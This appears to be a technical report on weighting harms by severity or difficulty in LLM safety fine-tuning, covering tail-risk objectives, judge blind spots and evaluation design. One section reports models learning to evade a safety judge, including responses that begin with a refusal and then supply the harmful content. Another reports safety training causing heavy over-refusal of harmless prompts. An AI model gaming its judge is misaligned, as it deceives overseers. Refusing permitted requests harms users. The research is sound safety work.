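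If the costs measured harm exactly, a developer who wants to minimize expected harm would be right to treat the two models as equal. But there is reason to worry more about the second model, because society may recover more easily from many small harms than from one catastrophe. The cost scale may also understate the worst harms, as the severity scales discussed earlier often seem to.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the tail directly. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs:

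$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a randomly chosen output, and $Q_C(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, so 99% of outputs cost no more than $Q_C(0.99)$. The table shows CVaR for the two models.

| Outputs included | 10% chance of cost 1 | 1% chance of cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
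| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CVaR distinguishes the models only if the tail is narrow enough. With a 10% tail, CVaR averages the second model's severe outputs with so many harmless ones that the two models get the same value.

CVaR also needs costs graded by severity. If every harmful output has a cost of 1 and 5% of outputs are harmful, the worst 1% of outputs have an average cost of 1. Reducing harmful outputs to 2% leaves that average unchanged, so a training objective based on it would not reflect the improvement.

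### Results from training on the tail

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) narrows training to the responses with the lowest rewards. The model first learns from every response in each batch, so that training covers successes as well as failures. The method then gradually drops the highest-reward responses until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains.

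The experiments used GPT-2, a small early language model, which had to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. For the most negative reviews, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before either kind of training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Risk-averse training also improved on RLHF in the two toxicity tasks, but by less. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the score for negative reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Risk-averse training slightly reduced fluency.

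These results support using the method for difficult prompts more than for rare failures. Chaudhary and colleagues chose the "tail" in their tests by how negative or toxic the prompt was, not by how bad the response was. When they varied the training tail on movie reviews, they kept the worst 20% to 40% of responses, a much larger share than the rare catastrophes that motivate the method.

Focusing on the tail might make other outputs worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small model, on tails of different sizes, and scored each copy on both narrow and broad tails. Higher scores are better.

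| Training tail | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% greatly improved the narrow tail and slightly improved the broad one. A toxicity task gave a similar result. Only the sentiment task suggests a trade-off, but the difference of 0.10 on the broad tail is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.25. These results are encouraging for developers who fear that suppressing the worst outputs will make mild ones more common. However, the safety score measures only harmfulness, so a model could score well by refusing more often.

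Liu and colleagues' own method trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the developer can adjust its caution after training. On the worst 20% of safety outputs, it scored 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained only for that tail. This could help a developer who serves both medical and casual users, but the smallest tail used in training was 10%.

A tail measure does not have to ignore everything outside the tail. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use spectral risk measures, which average the whole cost distribution but give more weight to higher costs:

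$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

The weights $w(q)$ never decrease as $q$ rises, and they average 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction gives CVaR. Mild weightings do little about rare failures. With $w(q) = 2q$, the two models in the earlier example have nearly equal risks of 0.190 and 0.199.

Their method, RAD, compares the model's cost distribution with that of the model before reinforcement learning. It requires

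$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_\pi$ are the cost quantiles before and after training, $\kappa$ is the required improvement, and the subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. The constraint therefore counts quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. It guarantees a lower spectral risk only if the improvement outweighs any worsening elsewhere. Chittepu and colleagues expect the worsening to shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

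Qwen2.5-3B was trained with RAD and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models and roughly equivalent limits. The RAD versions differ in their weights. The HarmBench column gives results on adversarial prompts, for which GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses.

| Method | Rated safe by the cost model | Average cost compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
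|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | No clear difference | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | No clear difference | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | Higher | 29% / 47% / 25% |

The exponential and CVaR versions also had a lower tail-weighted cost than Safe RLHF, each measured by its own weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF even though more of its responses were safe. Safe responses have negative costs, so the average was probably higher because the CVaR version's safe responses had costs closer to zero, not because it produced more harmful ones.

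The CVaR version scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness under the reward model, while the exponential version scored about the same. Exponential weights therefore look like the better compromise here. HarmBench is the only one of these measures that does not depend on the cost model used in training, and the advantage there is modest. RAD also avoids the problem with GRPO because it compares each response with the other sampled response to the same prompt without dividing by the standard deviation.

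Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons that record which response is less harmful, but not by how much. The tail of the model's scores may therefore differ from the tail of real-world severity. A developer who wants CVaR to target the worst harms needs to calibrate the scores first.

### A separate limit for the worst harms

An average or tail measure still allows some trade between harms. A separate limit does not. The developer sorts harmful outputs into tiers and solves

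$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_{\text{lower}}] \le \tau, \quad P(\text{severe}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first limit caps the average cost of the lower tiers, and the second caps the probability of severe outputs at $\varepsilon$. Each limit has its own multiplier, so a drop in insults cannot offset a rise in weapon instructions. The developer also chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of a severity ratio, and so does not need the poorly supported ratios in the published scales.

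In the worked example with four units of effort and no transfer, the result depends heavily on the limit set for the severe failure rate. A limit of 1% leaves the mild failure rate at 7.3%, and a limit of 0.5% doubles the mild rate to 14.7%. A limit of 0.2% can't be met, because spending all four units on the severe harm still leaves its rate at 0.37%. In real training, the multiplier would keep rising under such a limit, and the model could lose much of its helpfulness without ever meeting it.

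A limit also creates no pressure to improve once the model meets it. With a maximum of 1%, severe failure rates of 0.9% and 0.01% are equally acceptable. Adding a severity-weighted penalty to the limit would keep some pressure on the model to reduce its remaining failures. Very low limits are hard to check because doing so requires large test samples.

The tiers in OpenAI's safe-completion training govern what the model may say, not how often it may fail. The policy on illegal activity permits general information, such as an overview of common car theft methods, and forbids detailed instructions that would make a crime easier. If a user clearly states that they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse even information the policy would otherwise allow. The reward combines safety and helpfulness in one number, with no separate limit for the most severe harms.

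Because the two scores are multiplied, a response with $g = 0$ earns no reward, however helpful it is. This applies to each response separately, and a definite minor violation can trigger it as well as a catastrophic one. OpenAI contrasts its reward with the approach in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), which reports a preference for responses that follow policy and are more helpful. According to OpenAI, that approach balances the two goals implicitly, without a combined score for helpfulness and harm.

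### Severe outputs that training never samples

Like the uniform penalty, every reward and constraint described so far acts only on outputs the model produces during training. Suppose a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 responses. A batch of 256 responses, the size that Lee and colleagues use, has about a 2.5% chance of containing one. Over their run of 300 batches, the model would produce about eight. If the failure occurred once in a million responses, the model would probably produce none, and the penalty would have no effect however large it was.

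CVaR does not solve this. The worst 1% of a batch of 256 is two or three responses, and if the batch contains no severe failure, these will be mild failures or harmless answers. The method then trains against them, even though they may have little to do with the harm the developer most wants to prevent.

One solution is to find prompts on which the model fails more often. Kim and colleagues attacked their model after its first stage of training and added 800 of the resulting prompts to the reinforcement learning data. This makes failures more common in training, but the prompts no longer reflect ordinary use, so the failure rates on them are a poor guide to failure rates in deployment.

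Another solution keeps the prompts but can use probabilistic inference to find harmful responses. A second model learns to write the harmful responses that the main model could produce but rarely does. If the second model produces a severe response 10% of the time, 100 samples contain about ten examples. Training then weights each example by its probability under the main model divided by its probability under the second model. If the response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the main model, its weight is 0.001.

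The weights keep the estimated frequency correct, and the estimate is much less noisy than one from 100 ordinary samples, which would almost always contain no severe response. But the weights also keep the push against a rare output small, in proportion to its probability. A developer who considers the output especially harmful can multiply the push by a severity weight, which has an effect now that the samples include severe responses. The method still depends on the second model finding the relevant failures. If that model learns only one way of giving dangerous instructions, training may suppress that version and miss the others.

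### Harm that the judge misses

A severity weight also has no effect on harm that the judge fails to detect, since the weight multiplies a penalty of zero. Lee and colleagues studied this problem with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They focused on confident misses, which are harmful responses that the judge passes as safe with at least 93% confidence. Before training, Jev confidently missed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful (11.2%). It did not confidently flag any safe responses as harmful.

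Training against such a judge can have two effects, concentration and escape. In concentration, training removes detected harm faster than missed harm, so the amount of missed harm falls while its share of the remaining harm rises. In escape, the amount of missed harm increases because the model has moved towards outputs that the judge passes. To tell the two apart, Lee and colleagues had two other judges score the training responses but did not use their scores in the reward.

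With Jev's probability as the reward, the results suggested concentration. According to the main reference judge, missed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts.

When Lee and colleagues rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, which meets their criterion for escape. The rise was significant only on medical and mental health prompts. Under the second reference judge, the change on those prompts was not significant, but overall missed harm was also higher. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the rounded reward made the model look safer on HarmBench, where attack success fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

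The choice of judge matters as well as the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues used the probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, missed harm as measured by the second reference judge rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. The main reference judge labelled few of them unsafe, which is a good reason to monitor training with more than one judge.

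These estimates probably overstate missed harm. Human annotators reviewed responses from two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of the reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference judge had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of harmful. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both labelled any of these responses harmful. The missed responses may therefore be mostly borderline, but the sample is too small to rule out severe ones.

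A stronger judge may not find the confident misses either. Ten confident misses were harmful according to the final human labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one.

Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five severity levels. The comparison between probabilities and rounded labels suggests that finer grading could reduce escape, but a probability of harm is not a severity score. Larger penalties for severe harms could also train the model more strongly to produce those harms in forms the judge misses. A developer who uses severity-weighted rewards should therefore have people check some of the responses that the judge passes, especially on prompts where any harm would be severe.

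## Weighting by what the model still gets wrong

Instead of weighting harms uniformly or by severity, a developer can use difficulty weighting, which focuses training on the harms where the model still fails most often, whether mild or severe. If a model already refuses every request for a nerve agent, another hundred such requests will probably teach it little. The developer also doesn't have to choose severity ratios, because they can measure failure rates by running the model.

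### A margin for each category of harm

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, apply this idea to categories of harm. They argue that most preference-based methods reduce safety to a single number and apply it equally to every pair. The resulting model looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a few categories. Their method changes DPO in three steps:

1. It sets a separate safety constraint for each category, so good results in one cannot make up for failures in another.
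2. It gives each category its own margin, whereas SafeDPO uses one fixed margin for all of them.
3. It tightens a category's margin while the model still gives unsafe responses there, and relaxes it once the model catches up.

Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference-learning methods. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness overall, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. The overall improvement suggests that the gap did not shrink mainly because the best category got worse.

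The adjustable margin resembles the multiplier in Safe RLHF, and *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise gives each constraint its own adjustable penalty weight. A simple version for margins, which may differ from the rule in Cat-DPO, is

$$\delta_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \delta_k + \eta\,(p_k - \tau_k)\big),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the margin for category $k$, $p_k$ is its current failure rate, $\tau_k$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 10$ and a target of 2%, a category that fails 12% of the time gains 1.0 of margin at each update, and one that fails 1% of the time loses 0.1.

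The same mechanism can limit over-refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which studies changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activations, gives an example with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Stronger refusal of harmful prompts at first also increased refusal of harmless ones, but the penalty on false refusals then rose and corrected this over the first 150 steps.

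If every category has the same target, this kind of rule pushes them all towards the same failure rate. In the earlier worked example, equal failure rates minimized the number of failures but left much more severity-weighted harm than the best split. A category that cannot reach its target also causes a problem, because its margin keeps growing.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measure the difficulty of individual prompts. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised as role play, hypothetical questions and the like, and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they wanted to train. Three safety classifiers labelled each response, and a prompt's difficulty is the share of its 64 responses that at least two classifiers labelled harmful.

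They kept only prompts with both safe and harmful responses, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Almost all the excluded prompts had never produced a harmful response. For each remaining prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe responses at random as the target for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained one copy of each model on the hardest half of the prompts and another on a random half. Both copies had the same target for any prompt they shared, so their training differed only in which prompts they saw and in what order.

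In a second pair of runs, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer from the model. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and the refusal rate on similar harmless prompts from the same source.

| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: harmless refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
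| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone reduced attack success to 1–3%, but it taught the models to refuse harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Across two test sets, the refusal rate for these prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models also refused 32–55% of ordinary harmless prompts, up from about 5%. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal of the jailbreak-like prompts by at most 10 points, so the harmful prompts caused most of the increase.

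Mixing in harmless prompts undid part of the damage. The larger model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell to 30–51%, and the smaller model's fell to 52–72%, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

When training left out the harmless prompts, attack success was 1 point lower with the hardest half than with the random half for the larger model, and 0.2 points higher for the smaller one. In the mixed runs, the hardest half had a clearer advantage, reducing the remaining attack success by 35% for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one, or about 3 points in each case. But those models also had refusal rates 11 to 19 points higher on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Some of the gain from difficulty may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse. Gupta and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. They list only one random seed,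 so differences of a few points are uncertain.

Their difficulty score ignores severity, so a prompt that draws a mild insult half the time counts as harder than one that draws weapon instructions one time in ten. They suggest that future versions of the score could include the severity and variety of the harmful responses.

### Starting with the easy pairs

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also sort training data by difficulty, but their method starts with the easiest examples. They compare the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt with the safe and harmful responses in the dataset:

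$$\text{ease} = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^s}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^h}),$$

where $e$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. A pair is easy if the model already answers much as the safe response does.

Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the sorted pairs into three stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, with half of its pairs available a quarter of the way through. The model at the end of each stage becomes the DPO reference for the next.

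If training samples evenly from the available pairs, this schedule also makes easier pairs appear more often within each stage, which is roughly the opposite of difficulty weighting. A pair at position $d$ within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair, so the easiest pairs appear about twice as often as average and the hardest almost never appear.

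Kumar and colleagues started from three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been removed. The table gives the average harmful response rate on three test sets that differ from the training data.

| Method | Order of pairs | Updates the reference | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
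| Curri-DPO | Easy to hard by stage, random within stages | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Gradually expanding pool | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Gradually expanding pool within each stage | Yes | 9.9% |

Average attack success across five jailbreak methods fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% with Staged-Competence. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Over-refusal stayed near zero on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound unsafe. But the evaluation did not include harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, where Gupta and colleagues found the most over-refusal.

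Better ordering may not explain the whole improvement. Staged-Competence lowered the log-probability of harmful responses about three times as much as standard DPO, with the same number of training steps in almost every case. Updating the reference model probably contributes, since it resets every pair's gap to zero and so restores gradients that had shrunk as the gap grew. It cannot be the only cause, because Curri-DPO also updates the reference model and did much worse.

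### Small differences that still teach something

Difficulty can also mean that the two responses in a pair are close in quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study such pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with responses rated by language models. Here "margin" means the difference between the two responses' ratings, not the margin in the loss.

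Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and results worsened as the ratings of the two responses in a pair got closer. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. Other researchers have discarded such pairs, but Pang and colleagues use DPO on the pairs with clear differences, then run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the rest. This beat discarding the difficult pairs on their main measure, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Their full method, MixDPO, raised that rate from 9.4% with standard DPO to 14.4%, although it scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, another test of general ability.

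The gain depends on moving only the closest pairs, about a tenth of the data. Moving about half lowered the win rate to 3.8%, almost exactly what it was before preference training.

The harmful response in a mild pair, such as a slightly tactless joke, may be nearly as good as the safe one. Severity weighting would give this pair a small DPO weight or drop it, but the model might learn more from it through supervised fine-tuning on the safe response. This extrapolates from the experiment, which used helpfulness data. Severe pairs can also be close in quality, since two sets of weapon instructions can have almost equal ratings.

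These results suggest that the loss affects whether difficult examples help. In supervised fine-tuning, difficult examples helped both Gupta and colleagues and Pang and colleagues. In DPO, Liu and colleagues improved safety with CompassDPO by limiting the influence of the hardest pairs. The pattern is tentative because each group defines difficulty differently. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) instead weakens the signal from pairs whose preference is already obvious.

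### One severe harm and one mild harm

Suppose a model refuses a severe harm 99.9% of the time and a mild harm 80% of the time. Severity weighting favours the first, and difficulty weighting favours the second. Something like this happens in practice. After standard DPO, the models that Kumar and colleagues trained gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse but gave them to 42.3% of requests for unqualified professional advice. (Child sexual abuse made up only 1.8% of the test prompts, so the zero could hide a small failure rate.)

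In terms of expected harm, the value of a little more effort $a_k$ on harm $k$ is

$$V_k = n_k\, s_k \left(-\frac{dp_k}{da_k}\right),$$

which is exposure times severity times the reduction in the failure rate. If each unit of effort removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, as in the earlier worked example, that reduction is proportional to the failure rate itself. With equal exposure, the three rules then divide their attention as follows.

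| How much worse the severe harm is | Severity alone | Difficulty alone | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 to 1 for severe | 200 to 1 for mild | 20 to 1 for mild |
| 200 times | 200 to 1 for severe | 200 to 1 for mild | Equal |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 to 1 for severe | 200 to 1 for mild | 5 to 1 for severe |

The break-even point depends on how often users make each kind of request. If they make mild requests ten times as often as severe ones, the severe harm has to be 2,000 times as bad before it should get more of the next unit of training effort.

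How much training can still reduce failures matters just as much. If a fifth of responses to the mild requests fail but three quarters of those failures are judgement calls that more training cannot settle, the failure rate can fall by only 5 percentage points, and the break-even ratio drops from 200 to 50. Kumar and colleagues report standard DPO's highest failure rate, 51.8%, on prompts that were "not clearly harmful". Difficulty weighting would concentrate on these prompts, where the harm is probably low and the risk of over-refusal high. The remaining 0.1% failure rate on severe requests may come from unusual attacks that training on additional ordinary prompts would not prevent.

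These ratios describe where effort does the most good, but the loss weights needed to produce them depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model is already penalized more often for harms it produces more often, so a severity weight is enough, and adding a difficulty weight would count the failure rate twice. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't correct for this automatically, because every pair starts with the same weight in the gradient, however often the model fails on that prompt.

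Difficulty weighting also relies on seeing the failures. A prompt that fails 0.1% of the time has a 94% chance of producing no harmful response in 64 attempts, so Self-Mined Hardness would usually drop it. It takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer can run that many on the few prompts where a failure would be severe and far fewer elsewhere.

An adaptive method can combine the two principles by setting its target failure rates according to severity. Under the assumptions above, the best targets are inversely proportional to severity times exposure. If the severe harm is ten times as bad as the mild one and equally common, a 1% target for the mild harm implies a 0.1% target for the severe one. The model already meets the severe target, so the margin for the severe harm would not change, while the margin for the mild harm would tighten until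 its failure rate fell from 20% to 1%. If the severe harm were 1,000 times as bad, its target would be 0.001%, and the developer would need roughly 300,000 responses with no failures to be 95% confident that the model had met it.

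## Designing a fair comparison of the two

To find out whether severity weighting works, a developer can train one model with it and one without, then compare their failures. The two runs should differ only in how they divide the safety training among harms, but it is easy to change the total amount of training by accident.

### Keeping total suppression equal

Suppose one sample in ten is severe and gets a weight of 10, while the rest keep a weight of 1. The average weight is then 1.9, so the safety loss counts for nearly twice as much as in the uniform run. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a change in the scale of the whole loss. But if training also includes helpfulness data or a penalty on drift, the weighting increases the influence of the safety loss relative to those terms.

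Repeating each severe sample ten times causes a similar problem, because it makes the dataset, and therefore the number of updates per epoch, 1.9 times as large. Fraser and colleagues warn that when two datasets differ in size, training on both for the same number of epochs makes it impossible to tell whether the content or the number of training steps caused a difference in results.

If a weighted run uses more total suppression than the uniform run, the effect of the extra suppression can easily be mistaken for a benefit of weighting. In the worked example without transfer, the uniform run uses two units of effort on each harm. Compared with that run, a weighted run that uses two units on the mild harm and four on the severe one reduces severity-weighted harm by 79%, but a uniform run with the same six units would reduce it by 63%. With complete transfer, the split makes no difference,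 but raising the total from four units to six would lower both failure rates by 86%, and all of that improvement would wrongly be attributed to weighting.

A fair comparison therefore needs to match four things:

- **Samples and updates.** Both runs start from the same model, draw on the same dataset and take the same number of updates with the same batch size.
- **Total loss weight.** The weights average 1 across the dataset. With margins or penalties, both runs have the same average.
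- **Drift.** Both models end up about equally far from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Over-refusal.** Both models refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

The developer can fix the samples, updates and weights in advance, but not drift or over-refusal, which result from training. The developer should therefore train each method at several strengths, for instance by varying the learning rate or the size of the penalty, then compare failure rates where over-refusal is equal and report any remaining difference in drift. Both methods also need the same number of tuning attempts, or the comparison will favour the one that was tuned more.

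A third run that randomly reassigns the severity-weighted run's weights across samples is a useful control. It has the same total weight and similarly noisy updates, but the weights no longer depend on severity. If it does as well as the severity-weighted run, severity is not the reason for the gain.

Both methods also have to use the same rule for choosing which checkpoint to test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, on models trained to solve school maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful responses to 2.5% of safety prompts and solved 49.7% of the maths problems. The most accurate version gave harmful responses to 3.2% and solved 67.8%. If a developer compared the safest version of one method with the most accurate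 version of another, the results would reflect the different selection rules as well as the methods.

### What to report

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Residual failure rate at each severity level | Mild failures rising while severe ones fall, or the reverse |
| Severity-weighted total, under several sets of weights | A winner that depends on the weights |
| Tail measure, such as conditional value at risk | A few very harmful outputs behind a good average |
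| Over-refusal | Safety gained by refusing harmless requests |
| General ability and coherence | Damage to the model that looks like a change in safety |
| Variation across training seeds and repeated generations | A difference due to chance |

Over-refusal belongs on the list because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on any safety benchmark.

Coherence is easier to overlook. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions and found that some then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Their judge model, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For Qwen-3-8B, the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after this fine-tuning. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and rises when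 the text is incoherent.

Incoherence can also make a model look safer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests at the highest temperature setting, where the model's word choices are most random. He suggests that the outputs may have been too garbled to help. Large severity weights could damage a model's writing in the same way, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of safety unless the answers still make sense.

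The tail measure needs its own error bar, which is wider than that of an average. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple estimate. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ outputs with costs $c_i$, it amounts to

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(c_i,\,q)\big)}{n}},$$

where $q$ is the cost at which the tail begins. If costs follow an exponential distribution, the standard error for the worst 1% of 1,000 outputs is about 14 times that of the ordinary average. Only ten outputs fall in that tail.

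### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose two models answer the same test prompts. Model A gives 30 mildly harmful answers and 2 severely harmful ones, as a severity-weighted model might. Model B gives 10 mildly harmful answers and 5 severely harmful ones.

| Weight of mild : severe | Model A | Model B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 36 | 25 | B |
| 1 : 24 | 78 | 130 | A |

The models tie when a severe failure is about 6.7 times as bad as a mild one. This break-even ratio is more informative than a single total because readers can apply their own view of how much worse a severe failure is.

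The break-even ratio is uncertain because it depends on so few severe failures. With one more for A and one fewer for B, it would jump to 20. If the two models were equally likely to fail on severe prompts, seven severe failures would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 5 about 45% of the time. If they were equally likely to fail on mild prompts, 40 mild failures would split at least as unevenly as 30 and 10 only about 0.2% of the time. The test therefore gives strong evidence that A fails more often on mild prompts, but almost none that it fails less often on severe ones.

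The weights 1, 8 and 24 mentioned earlier come from NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Its 100 cases are modelled on real requests by doctors for a specialist's opinion. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much benefit or harm it could bring. A model makes an error when it recommends a harmful action or omits a necessary one, and each error counts as mild, moderate or severe.

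Wu and colleagues chose the weights by ranking the models under many sets of weights. They compared each ranking with those from neighbouring sets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. They then picked the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95 in a region where the rankings were stable. With 20 models, a tau of 0.95 means that about 5 of the 190 pairs change order.

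This test shows that small changes to the weights hardly affect the ranking, which is useful for a leaderboard. It doesn't show that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, or that the ranking would stay the same under very different weights. In the example above, both 1:3 and 1:24 would pass, because small changes to either leave the winner the same. A comparison of weighted and uniform training therefore needs to cover the whole plausible range of ratios.

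NOHARM also offers a way to include unhelpfulness in the total, which is to count omissions as errors. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing and found that it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the 20 recent language models and four clinical tools in their main analysis. At least for medical questions, then, some refusals are severe failures.

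### How many prompts a comparison needs

If a model fails on none of $n$ independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$, or about 1% for 300 prompts. SORRY-Bench, the safety benchmark that Fraser and colleagues use, has 440 prompts in 44 categories, or ten per category. If a model has no failures in a category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is still 26%.

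*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, argues against relying on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. Common error bars use a normal approximation based on this theorem. When a test finds no failures, that approximation gives an error bar of zero width, as if the model could never fail. An exact binomial interval avoids this.

Telling two models apart takes many more prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two models tested on the same prompts:

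$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[v_A + v_B - 2\rho\sqrt{v_A v_B}\,\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the failure rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' failures on the same prompt. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Failure rates | Prompts needed, no correlation | Prompts needed, correlation of 0.5 |
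|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 100 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 12,400 |

Showing that one model fails half as often as another takes about ten times as many prompts when failures are ten times rarer. Models usually already refuse requests involving severe harms most reliably, so these harms need the largest test sets, but they often have the fewest prompts.

Kotawala also notes that three of the five power calculators and formulas he checked return a sample size that users may be tempted to multiply by $1-\rho$. Doing so gives only about half the correct number, which in the middle row means about 560 prompts instead of 1,200.

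Rewording existing prompts is an easy way to enlarge a test set, but it adds less information than the same number of new prompts would. NOHARM has ten variants of each case, and results within a case are strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered data, its 1,100 items provide only about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they compute error bars.

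Another option is to test severe harms with jailbreaks, which raise the failure rates. If an attack raises rates of 2% and 1% to 20% and 10%, about 200 prompts are enough to detect the difference. However, the model that resists attacks better may not fail less often in ordinary use.

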